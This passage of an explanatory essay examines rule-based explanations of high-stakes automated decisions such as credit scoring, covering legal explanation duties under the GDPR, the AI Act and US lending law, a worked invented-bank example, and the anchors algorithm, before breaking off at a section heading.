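# Rule-based explanations for high-stakes automated decisions: what they promise, how they are computed and whether they help

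## Automated decisions about people and the rules offered to explain them

A rule-based explanation gives the reason for a computer program's output as an if-then statement. For example, a bank whose program refuses a loan application might explain the refusal with the rule "if an applicant has a late payment on record and a new job, then the bank refuses." This kind of program is a classifier, which uses the recorded facts about a case to assign it to one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as approve or refuse. People most want such rules when the classifier is too complex to follow or its workings are kept secret, and when its output denies someone a loan, a job or their liberty.

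### Where classifiers decide, or help to decide

Credit scoring is an everyday example. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the German credit bureau SCHUFA, a private company, stores data on more than 68 million people. Its score affects whether a person gets a loan or a mobile phone contract, and people looking for a flat often have to buy a SCHUFA report first. The exact calculation was a closely guarded trade secret until recently, according to *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026); since 20 November 2026 the company has had to disclose what influences a score most. How much it must explain is still in dispute. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the judgments in four cases on that question and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (ntv, 2026).

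The European Court of Justice has limited when a company that sells scores can argue that somebody else makes the decision. According to the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's summary of the court's ruling against SCHUFA, a score itself counts as an automated decision when a contract depends heavily on it.

The same question arises in the American hiring case *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley alleges that the screening tools in Workday's recruiting software discriminate against older applicants, among others. In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together because they had plausibly alleged one common policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined. On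 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group. It argued that recruiters at each employer, not Workday, made the decisions, and that for the great majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday also argued that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

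These are one side's arguments, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027. If the last point is right, the applicants could not tell from the outcome whether a classifier had played any part. That would be a problem for more people than the plaintiffs, because someone who doesn't know a classifier was involved cannot ask for an explanation of its output.

Public authorities use classifiers too. Benefit offices have used risk scores to choose which claims to check for fraud. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with the child welfare department of a Colorado county, where teams of social workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse. A model trained on 461 features predicts how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years and gives the team a score from 1 to 20. The team spends five to ten minutes on a case, considers the score along with other information,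 and makes the decision itself.

The standard example in bail and sentencing is COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, kept its workings secret. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) recounts that journalists at ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black people as high risk twice as often as white people, and that among those who did, it rated white people as low risk twice as often as black people.

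### Why these classifiers are hard to read

Secrecy is the simpler obstacle to explaining an automated decision, since a court or a legislature can lift it. The form of the model is a harder one. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), a review for practitioners, distinguishes three grades of transparency. At the highest, a person can work through the whole model in their head. At the next, they can break it into parts and explain each part. At the lowest, they can at least analyse mathematically the procedure that leads to the output. The review's comparison places three widely used families of classifier outside all three grades: tree ensembles, which pool the outputs of many decision trees; support vector machines, which draw a boundary between classes in a space of many dimensions; and neural networks with several layers. The field calls such classifiers black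 boxes, a term that also covers programs whose workings are merely secret.

A model with a simple form can still be too large to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can reasonably be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. The Colorado model is a LASSO regression, which adds up weighted features and drops many of the less useful ones. The calculation is simple, but a team with a few minutes per case is unlikely to trace a score back through however many of the 461 features remain.

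A classifier whose workings no one has examined can also be wrong in ways that its test results do not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to sort internet posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it correctly classified 94 percent of posts it had not been trained on. Their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. Such errors do more harm when a classifier judges people. Guidotti and colleagues cite a program that screened applicants to a London medical school in the 1970s and 1980s. Its data did not include ethnicity, but it marked down ethnic minorities based on their surnames and places of birth.

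### An imaginary bank

A small invented bank makes the vocabulary easier to pin down. It records four yes-or-no facts about each applicant: a late payment (L), heavy debt (D), a new job (J) and low income (N). A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the bank refuses the loan when

2L + 2D + J + N ≥ 3.

Four yes-or-no facts allow 16 different profiles. Suppose that all 16 are equally likely. The bank then refuses 10 of them:

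| | Neither J nor N | J only | N only | J and N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither L nor D | 0, approve | 1, approve | 1, approve | 2, approve |
| L only | 2, approve | 3, refuse | 3, refuse | **4, refuse** |
| D only | 2, approve | 3, refuse | 3, refuse | 4, refuse |
| L and D | 4, refuse | 5, refuse | 5, refuse | 6, refuse |

The example applicant has a late payment, a new job and a low income, but no heavy debt. Her score is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 (in bold above), and the bank refuses her.

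Now suppose the formula is hidden, and the applicant knows only her own four facts and the outcome. Whoever explains the refusal to her may have more access. The bank's staff could look up the formula, and an outside auditor might be allowed to submit invented profiles and record the results. Guidotti and colleagues observe that little research addresses harder situations, where nobody may query the black box freely or some of its features are unknown.

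Each of L, D, J and N is a feature, one recorded fact that the classifier uses. A condition is a test on a feature, such as "has a new job" or "has no heavy debt" in this example. For a numerical feature, the test would be a threshold, such as an income below 20,000 euros. A rule has one or more conditions in its "if" part and an outcome in its "then" part. The "if" part can contain "or" and "not" as well as "and", but Guidotti and colleagues note that methods for extracting rules usually use only "and".

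A rule's coverage is the share of cases to which it applies, and its precision is the share of those cases in which the classifier gives the outcome the rule states. The rule "if late payment and new job, then refuse" applies to 4 of the 16 profiles, so its coverage is 25 percent. The bank refuses all 4, so the rule's precision is 100 percent. The shorter rule "if late payment, then refuse" applies to 8 profiles, which doubles the coverage to 50 percent. Its precision is lower, at 87.5 percent, because the bank refuses 7 of the 8 applicants but approves the one whose only problem is the late payment.

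Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation agrees with the classifier it explains. It is calculated like accuracy, but with the black box's outputs in place of the true answers. Suppose someone summarizes the bank's practice as "refuse everyone with a late payment and approve everyone else". That summary matches the formula on 7 of the 8 profiles with a late payment, but on only 5 of the 8 without one, because the bank refuses the other 3 for heavy debt combined with something else. The summary's fidelity is 12 out of 16, or 75 percent.

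An explanation can match a bad classifier perfectly, so a good match doesn't show that the bank is right to refuse anyone. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29 percent of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points across the three big American credit bureaus, Experian, TransUnion and Equifax. A gap that size could cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. For these consumers, a faithful explanation of one bureau's score may be a poor guide to another bureau's score.

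A rule gives grounds for the outcome that occurred, while a counterfactual is a changed version of the case that would have received a different outcome. Without the late payment, the applicant's score would fall to 2 and the bank would approve her. With only a settled job or only a higher income, she would still score 3 and be refused, but with both she would score 2 and be approved.

Explanations also differ in how many of the classifier's decisions they cover. A local explanation, such as "You had a late payment and a new job, so we refused", covers one decision. A global explanation covers every decision the classifier could make. For the imaginary bank, an exact global explanation is that it refuses anyone with two or more of the four marks, unless the only two are a new job and a low income. Real classifiers can seldom be described exactly in so few words. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore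 ask only that an explanation match the model near the case being explained. They warn that a feature that matters a lot overall may matter little for a particular person, or vice versa.

### Explaining a model and replacing it

Rules play two roles in automated decisions about people, and the two are easy to confuse because the rules can look identical. In the first, another model makes the decision, and someone derives a rule afterwards to explain it. That rule may be unfaithful to the model, and no customer could tell by reading it. In the second, the rules are themselves the classifier. Guidotti and colleagues call building such a model "transparent box design", and distinguish it from explaining a black box as a whole, explaining one of its outcomes or inspecting its behaviour with charts.

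The imaginary bank could scrap its formula and run on an ordered list of rules, stopping at the first line that fits:

1. If there is neither a late payment nor heavy debt, approve.
2. Otherwise, if there is a new job, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if there is a low income, refuse.
4. Otherwise, if there are both a late payment and heavy debt, refuse.
5. Otherwise, approve.

This list gives the same answer as the formula for all 16 profiles. Fidelity is no longer an issue, because there is no second model for the list to misrepresent. The list can still be misread, though. Our applicant's case stops at line 2, and a clerk might copy that line into her letter as "if new job, then refuse". On its own, that rule is false for 2 of the 8 profiles with a new job. Guidotti and colleagues point out that nobody can interpret a rule in an ordered list without the rules above it, which is one reason such lists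 can be harder to understand than they look.

Some researchers argue that lenders and courts should use only models that people can read, and SCHUFA has recently moved partway in that direction. In March 2026 it announced a new standard score based on twelve criteria, down from about 100. According to SCHUFA, each criterion earns points that consumers can add up to get a score between 100 and 999. The company calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. The score uses a points table rather than if-then rules, but it belongs with the ordered list above because the published points determine the score directly, without a hidden model.

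It is less certain that a given decision relies on the readable model. SCHUFA's *are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about a quarter of the companies that had used the older industry scores had moved to the new one. The company expected about half of all customers to be using it by the end of 2026. Hesse, summarising an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reports that SCHUFA also offers lenders a separate mortgage score, which they request about 300 times a week, and that some large customers can draw on a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replies that it never promised to offer only one score. That may well be true, but mortgage applicants could study all twelve criteria of the new score and still not have seen the model their bank used. Banks also combine the score with their own data, so even a fully readable score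 leaves part of the decision unexplained.

### From neural networks to single decisions

Researchers were already using simpler models to explain complex ones in the 1990s, when Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik extracted rules and small decision trees from trained neural networks. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* traces the criteria people still use to assess explanations, including comprehensibility and fidelity, to their work. Explanations in that period usually covered the whole network. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues shifted attention to single decisions with LIME, which treats any classifier as a black box, varies one case at random, records how the output changes and fits a small weighted list of features to the result. Two years later the same three researchers proposed anchors, which replace the weights with a rule, and Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals,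 which explain a decision without opening the model. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, with clauses that give people some right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, though legal scholars disagreed about how far that right went. Shortly before the regulation took effect, Guidotti and colleagues thought the right would remain a "dead letter" unless somebody could build the technology to honour it.

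## What a rule-based explanation promises the person who receives it

Suppose the imaginary bank sends its applicant a one-line letter: "You had a late payment on record and a new job, so we refused." The sentence is true, but she could take it in four ways. She might read it as the bank's grounds for refusing her. She might use it to predict what the bank will decide about her brother, who also has a late payment and a new job. She might read it as advice on recourse, meaning what to change before she applies again. Or she might use it for contestation, meaning to show the bank that it got her case wrong and should reverse the refusal. These four promises are easy to confuse, and a rule can fulfil one without fulfilling another.

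### Grounds, foresight, recourse and contestation

A rule states the grounds of a decision only if its conditions are true of the applicant, the classifier used those features, and together they were enough for the outcome. The letter meets these requirements, since the applicant's late payment and new job together score 3, which is the bank's threshold. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) sets a similar minimum: an explanation must be based on the decision function and the case at hand, so a developer cannot simply invent one, and ideally somebody could check it.

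A rule can predict decisions perfectly without meeting that minimum. Suppose everyone who applies through a certain broker happens to have heavy debt and a low income. The rule "if the application came through the broker, then refuse" would then be right every time, so applicants could use it to foresee the decision. But it would not give them the grounds for the decision, because the bank's formula has no term for brokers.

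A subtler weakness is that the letter omits the applicant's low income, which the formula also counted against her. A late payment plus a low income scores 3 as well, so the bank could have sent an equally true letter naming those two facts. That letter would also have omitted something that counted against her. Both letters state "the grounds" if that means any set of facts that was enough for refusal, but neither does if it means everything that counted.

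A rule gives the applicant foresight about other people's cases, or their own future ones, only if it covers those cases with high precision and the bank keeps using the same classifier. The rule in the letter correctly forecasts the brother's outcome, but it misses 6 of the bank's 10 refusals and forecasts no approvals. A rule that listed all four of the applicant's facts would state the grounds more fully but cover only one profile. The shorter rule "if late payment, then refuse" covers more profiles with a single error, which makes it useful for forecasting, but it misstates the grounds because a late payment alone is not enough for a refusal.

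The letter helps the applicant least with recourse. To have recourse, she must be able to work out a change that would bring approval and be able to make it, and the bank must still be using the same formula when she returns. Staying in her job until it no longer counts as new would not be enough to get her approved, though she might naturally conclude from the letter that it would. The letter gives facts that were enough for a refusal, and removing one of them does not guarantee that the rest of her file is good enough for an approval. Removing the late payment would be enough, but she cannot undo it.

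A rule with an "or" would serve her better: among applicants without heavy debt, the bank refuses those who have a late payment together with a new job or a low income, and approves the rest. She can see from this that she needs both a settled job and a higher income. A counterfactual would give her the same advice in fewer words: "With a settled job and a higher income, you would have been approved." But it would offer recourse without the full grounds for the refusal, because it leaves out the late payment, which accounts for half of her score.

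To contest the decision, she has to show that something is wrong, such as a false entry in her file, the use of a feature the law forbids, or a criterion that has no bearing on repayment. Suppose the late payment belongs to someone else with the same name. The letter then gives her strong grounds for a challenge, because correcting the entry would get her approved without any change in her own circumstances. If the entry is accurate, the letter gives her much less to dispute.

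A true rule can also leave out the factor most worth disputing. The London medical school program described earlier marked applicants down for their surnames and places of birth. If an applicant's grades were low enough for rejection on their own, a rule about grades would have been true, but it would not have told her that her surname also counted against her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that people who want to contest a decision need more than an explanation. They also need the feature values the decision maker used, a limited number of queries to the model with altered inputs, a chance to supply further facts, and information about predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models can disagree about the same person.

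### Whether giving a rule counts as giving reasons

There is a simple argument for sending people rules:

1. Whoever makes a grave decision about a person owes that person reasons.
2. A rule that explains the decision states reasons for it.
3. So whoever supplies such a rule has discharged the duty.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh published an influential defence of the right to explanation in 2022. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), she bases this right on informed self-advocacy, roughly a person's ability to press her own interests with the institutions that make decisions about her, and regards contesting decisions as central to self-advocacy. Some legal scholars, including Mendoza and Bygrave, derive the right to explanation from the right to contest decisions. Critics such as Taylor, and Karlan and Kugelberg, argue that the right to explanation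 needs a very different target or should be rejected.

If people are owed reasons so that they can contest decisions, an accurate rule that gives them nothing to contest does not meet that obligation. So even someone who agrees that people are owed reasons should hesitate to accept the conclusion.

The claim that a rule states reasons is weaker still, because "reason" can mean either what caused the refusal or a consideration in favour of refusing. Suppose the bank's formula added a point for applying on a Tuesday. The rule "if late payment and Tuesday application, then refuse" would describe the formula correctly without giving a good reason to refuse anyone. The bank's real formula, 2L + 2D + J + N, likewise doesn't explain why a new job should count against an applicant, or why it should count half as much as a late payment. Any justification would lie in repayment records or in the bank's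 lending policy. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which takes credit scoring as its example, argues that the law should care about justification more than explanation.

A defender of rules could reply that the bank only has to disclose its grounds, and the applicant can judge them for herself. If she were told about the Tuesday point, she would see that it was no reason to refuse her. This reply saves much of the argument, but it requires the rule to be complete enough to expose any dubious ground. The bank can usually choose among several true rules, so it could name the late payment and the low income and never mention Tuesday. If she does object to a criterion, she needs to know why the bank uses it, and the rule does not include that reason. On this reading, a rule can start to discharge the duty, but the bank still has to defend its criteria.

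### What the law asks for

Three European laws and one American law are directly relevant to the letter. None of them specifically requires a rule or guarantees that a person will be able to predict other decisions.

| | Grounds | Foresight | Recourse | Contestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes | No | Suggested, not required | Yes, as the purpose |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Yes | No | No | Yes, with a right to a review |
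| AI Act, Article 86 | In part | No | No | Indirectly |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes, the principal ones | No | No | Indirectly |

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. This right applies at least to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* points out that the regulation mentions explanation explicitly only in recital 71, which is part of its preamble.

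On 27 February 2025, the European Court of Justice ruled on what the clause requires in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court had already ruled that Dun & Bradstreet Austria broke the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked what the company had to do in practice.

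According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. The judgment itself, in a passage quoted by datenschutz-notizen, adds that the explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

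The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation should give the grounds for the decision, so the imaginary bank's letter probably falls short. It doesn't tell the applicant that the bank also counted her low income and checked her for heavy debt. Sending her the formula might not be enough either, because the Court held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. However, the Court was presumably considering algorithms longer than this four-term formula.

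The Court only suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. As recourse this is limited, because the counterfactual concerns the decision already made and does not bind the company next time. The explanation must, however, enable her to understand and challenge the decision, which is its stated purpose. Article 22(3) separately gives her the right to contest the decision, to express her view and to obtain human intervention. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* quotes the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who call the right to contest "barely articulated" in the regulation.

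A company that invokes trade secrets must now give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled that national laws may not deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. How much a company must disclose in a given case remains contested, as the SCHUFA cases sent back to Dresden show.

The Consumer Credit Directive covers decisions that the GDPR may not. Article 18(8), as reproduced by Lawplayer, applies when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a decision is covered even if a loan officer also takes part. The borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. She can also contest the decision by expressing her point of view and requesting a review of both the assessment and its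 outcome, according to Guillem Izquierdo in *Los derechos del consumidor*. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*. Because it is a directive, borrowers have to rely on the national laws that implement it.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision but requires less detail. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as a credit-scoring system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

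That wording suits decisions that people make with a classifier's help. In the Colorado county described earlier, social workers see a risk score before they decide whether to investigate a family. If Article 86 applied there, a rule explaining the score would not be enough, because the family could also ask what role the score played in the decision. The article does not itself create a procedure for contesting a decision, but according to a business manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), people often need the explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

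Article 86 may have little practical effect because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. AlgoSoc argues that it remains secondary to the GDPR. Someone refused a loan would probably turn to the GDPR or the credit directive before the AI Act.

Its starting date is also not entirely clear. In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and postponed many duties, partly because technical standards were late. The amended timetable, given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) concludes that it has applied since 2 August 2026.

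That is the natural reading, but Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the delayed sections. A bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain. Its customer could answer that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists. A court may have to decide between these readings, because the timetable does not resolve the question.

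A person entitled to an explanation may still get a poor one. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* observes that for roughly sixteen months people can demand an explanation of a credit decision made by an AI agent, but nobody is yet required to keep the records needed to construct one. Without those records, it would be hard to check whether a rule states the actual grounds for the decision.

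American law is older and more mechanical. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must send an adverse-action notice that either states its reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, it must disclose the factors it actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, but it need not describe how or why a factor counted against her.

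The commentary accepts several ways of picking the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants. At the imaginary bank, the average applicant gets 1 point for late payments and half a point each for a new job and a low income. Our applicant gets 2, 1 and 1, so her notice would list the late payment first, followed by the new job and the low income. This notice would be more complete than the bank's one-line letter, but it would be a poor guide to recourse because she still could not tell which combinations were enough for a refusal. The notice must also state that the law forbids discrimination in lending and name the responsible agency, so she would know where to complain, but she would have no right to a review.

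The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders who use complex algorithms are not exempt from these requirements. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the bureau's guidance as increasingly requiring explainability. But the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, and it is unclear how much weight the circulars still carry in its enforcement. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it applies whatever the status of the circulars.

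### Ranking explanation methods against the AI Act

A bank that wants to comply with the AI Act still has to choose an explanation method. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation includes irrelevant features, whether similar cases get similar explanations, and how short the explanation is. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one. A legal expert on the team decided which properties each part of the Act requires.

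For Article 86 they required faithfulness to the model, robustness and brevity. The formula averages the ratings within each of these groups, counting partial requirements at half weight, and then averages the three groups. Dividing each rating by five reproduces the published totals, and the same arithmetic gives the other figures below:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
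| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| RuleFit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Surrogate decision trees | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

SHAP ranks first, although it divides a classifier's output among the features as positive and negative contributions rather than producing rules. Anchors rank second. They are short rules under which the outcome stays the same with high probability when other features vary. RuleFit combines rules taken from many decision trees with weighted features, and RuleSHAP uses SHAP to make those rules more faithful. CEM and DiCE, two methods related to counterfactuals, tie with RuleSHAP.

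Anchors rank second among the nine methods eligible for Article 86 because they are brief. Without the brevity group, they would fall to seventh. They get the lowest possible rating for stability because their random search can return different rules for similar cases. Sovrano and colleagues tested their ranking by shifting the legal weights up or down by as much as 0.2, and the order did not change. They did not vary the ratings or the equal weight of the three groups, which are the more debatable choices.

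The researchers warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance, and they have not yet tried the framework on real deployments. No refused applicant took part, so the totals do not measure whether anyone could use these explanations to contest a decision. For Article 86, they recommend using faithful methods such as SHAP, RuleSHAP or CEM, and adding simpler rules or counterfactuals for readers who need a short explanation.

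## Rules that almost always hold: anchors

Anchors, the short rules that came second in that ranking, address a fault in LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, point out that a reader can't tell from LIME's weights which other cases they fit. For example, when a classifier sorts sentences into positive and negative, LIME's explanation of "This movie is not bad" can mislead a reader into thinking that "not" generally makes a sentence positive. The anchor for the same sentence is the pair "not" and "bad", which clearly applies only where both words appear.

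### What counts as an anchor

The definition needs a way to vary the case. A perturbation distribution, D, is a recipe for generating random variations of a case x. For a loan applicant, it might keep some facts and replace the rest with another applicant's. Let f be the classifier and A a rule that is true of x. The precision of A is then

prec(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), where z is a random variation from D that satisfies A.

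The rule is an anchor if prec(A) ≥ τ, where the threshold τ is usually 0.95. Nobody can calculate this probability exactly for an arbitrary black box, so Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for confidence that the rule meets the threshold:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is a small allowance for error. Coverage here means the probability that a random variation from D satisfies A. If several rules qualify, the one with the widest coverage is best.

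Suppose that D makes the imaginary bank's 16 profiles equally likely. These are some of the rules that could explain our applicant's refusal:

| Conditions in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 100% |
| Late payment | 87.5% | 50% |
| New job | 75% | 50% |
| Low income | 75% | 50% |
| No heavy debt | 37.5% | 50% |
| Late payment, new job | 100% | 25% |
| Late payment, low income | 100% | 25% |
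| Late payment, no heavy debt | 75% | 25% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the anchor is "if late payment, then refuse". At 0.95, that rule no longer qualifies, and two others tie for the best anchor. One includes her new job and the other her low income, and which one she receives depends on chance in the sampling. The last row shows that an extra condition can lower a rule's precision, in this case because the condition is having no heavy debt, which counts in an applicant's favour.

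### How the search works

With four facts there are only 16 possible rules to check. With 23 there are more than eight million, so the algorithm builds rules up instead of trying them all:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to everyone.
2. Form new candidates by adding one more true condition to each rule kept so far.
3. Estimate the candidates' precision by sampling, and keep the most precise few.
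4. If any of these meets the threshold with enough confidence, record it as an anchor, and remember the one with the widest coverage.
5. Drop every candidate whose coverage is no wider than that of the best anchor so far, since further conditions can only narrow it. Return to step 2 until no candidates remain.

The third step uses most of the computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the slot machine that pays out most often in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. A pull generates one variation that satisfies the rule and runs the classifier on it, and it pays out if the outcome stays the same.

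An existing algorithm called KL-LUCB chooses which rules to sample. It keeps a confidence interval around each rule's estimated precision. In each round it samples the rule with the highest estimate and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is no more than a small tolerance, ε, above the first rule's lower bound. At the bank, "no heavy debt" would soon look very unlikely to be the best rule, and the algorithm would use few further queries on it.

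The "KL" stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If a share p of n samples kept the outcome, the interval contains every q for which n × KL(p, q) is at most some limit. The simplest limit is ln(1/δ), which is about 3 when δ is 0.05. With that limit, 59 refusals in a row are enough to put "late payment and new job" above a threshold of 0.95. Confirming that "late payment" passes 0.85 would take roughly 1,160 samples, because its true precision, 0.875, is so close to the threshold. Rules this close to the threshold therefore use far more of the queries. KL-LUCB needs more samples than these figures suggest, because it makes many comparisons and so uses a stricter limit.

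Keeping several candidates in step 3 is called beam search. A search that kept only the best rule could never undo a poor early choice, and it would return the first short anchor it found, even if another had wider coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten candidates, set ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, and left open how much these settings matter.

Other implementations use different settings. Seldon's *anchor tabular*, the documentation for a tool in the Alibi software library, lists the same default threshold of 0.95 but sets δ to 0.1, the tolerance to 0.15 and the number of candidates to one. Keeping only one candidate brings back the narrow search that beam search was meant to replace. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports a δ of 0.6, which by the paper's own definition requires only 40 percent confidence that a rule meets the threshold. Two organisations could therefore both tell applicants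 that their rules are "95 percent precise" after checking the claim in very different ways.

### The first tests

Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for classifiers trained on three sets of records: the incomes of American adults, the later arrests of people released from prison in North Carolina, and loans from the website Lending Club. In one loan anchor, a credit score of 649 or less was enough on its own for the classifier to predict a bad loan. For the prison data, one anchor predicted a new arrest for someone who was male, black and unmarried, had one to five prior offences, and had committed a crime that was not against property. The researchers concluded that this classifier would be unfair in bail decisions. A defendant who received that rule would have something to contest. But the method isn't designed to find objectionable grounds. It would have favoured a rule without race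 if that rule had been as precise and covered more people.

The researchers then tested the anchors on simulated users, which were programs that applied the explanation of one case to new cases. With an anchor, the program predicted the stated outcome wherever the rule applied and made no prediction elsewhere. It was less clear how a user would apply a LIME explanation, so the researchers simulated two kinds of user. One applied LIME's weights to every case, and the other used them only when they gave a confident answer. The researchers tuned the cut-off for confidence on the test data to match the anchors' precision.

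| Data and classifier | Anchor precision | LIME precision, applied to every case | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage, tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
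| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Lending, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Lending, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Lending, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The anchors were precise, as intended, although two of the nine averages fell slightly below the 95 percent threshold. This can happen because the threshold applies to generated variations, while the test used real records. The comparison with the first kind of LIME user is a little unfair, since LIME's weights explain only a neighbourhood and should not be applied everywhere. Anchors and the second kind of user, which no real person could imitate, were about even on coverage, with LIME's wider in five of the nine rows.

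I would not make much of LIME's poorer results, but the coverage figures matter for the people affected. The average anchor for the rearrest network applied to about one person in ninety, so it might explain one prisoner's score but be almost useless for predicting anyone else's. A well-chosen set of anchors covers more. When the researchers picked anchors one at a time to cover as many new cases as possible, ten covered about half the cases for the boosted trees trained on the prison data. That would help an auditor more than an applicant, who normally receives one rule. A study of 26 students tested how people fared with anchors.

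Anchors also grow long near a decision boundary. One man in the income data was a married, white, blue-collar high school graduate, and the classifier gave him a 57 percent chance of earning more than $50,000. His anchor needed nine of the twelve recorded facts:

- country: United States
- capital loss: low
- race: white
- relationship: husband
- marital status: married
- age: over 28 and up to 37
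- sex: male
- education: high school graduate
- occupation: blue-collar

Almost any change to his record would have changed the outcome. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule shows little except that the case was close, and that LIME may be preferable here. In lending, applicants who narrowly missed approval are among the close cases, so they are likely to get the rules that are hardest to read, even though they may well benefit most from an explanation.

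### How the samples shape the rule

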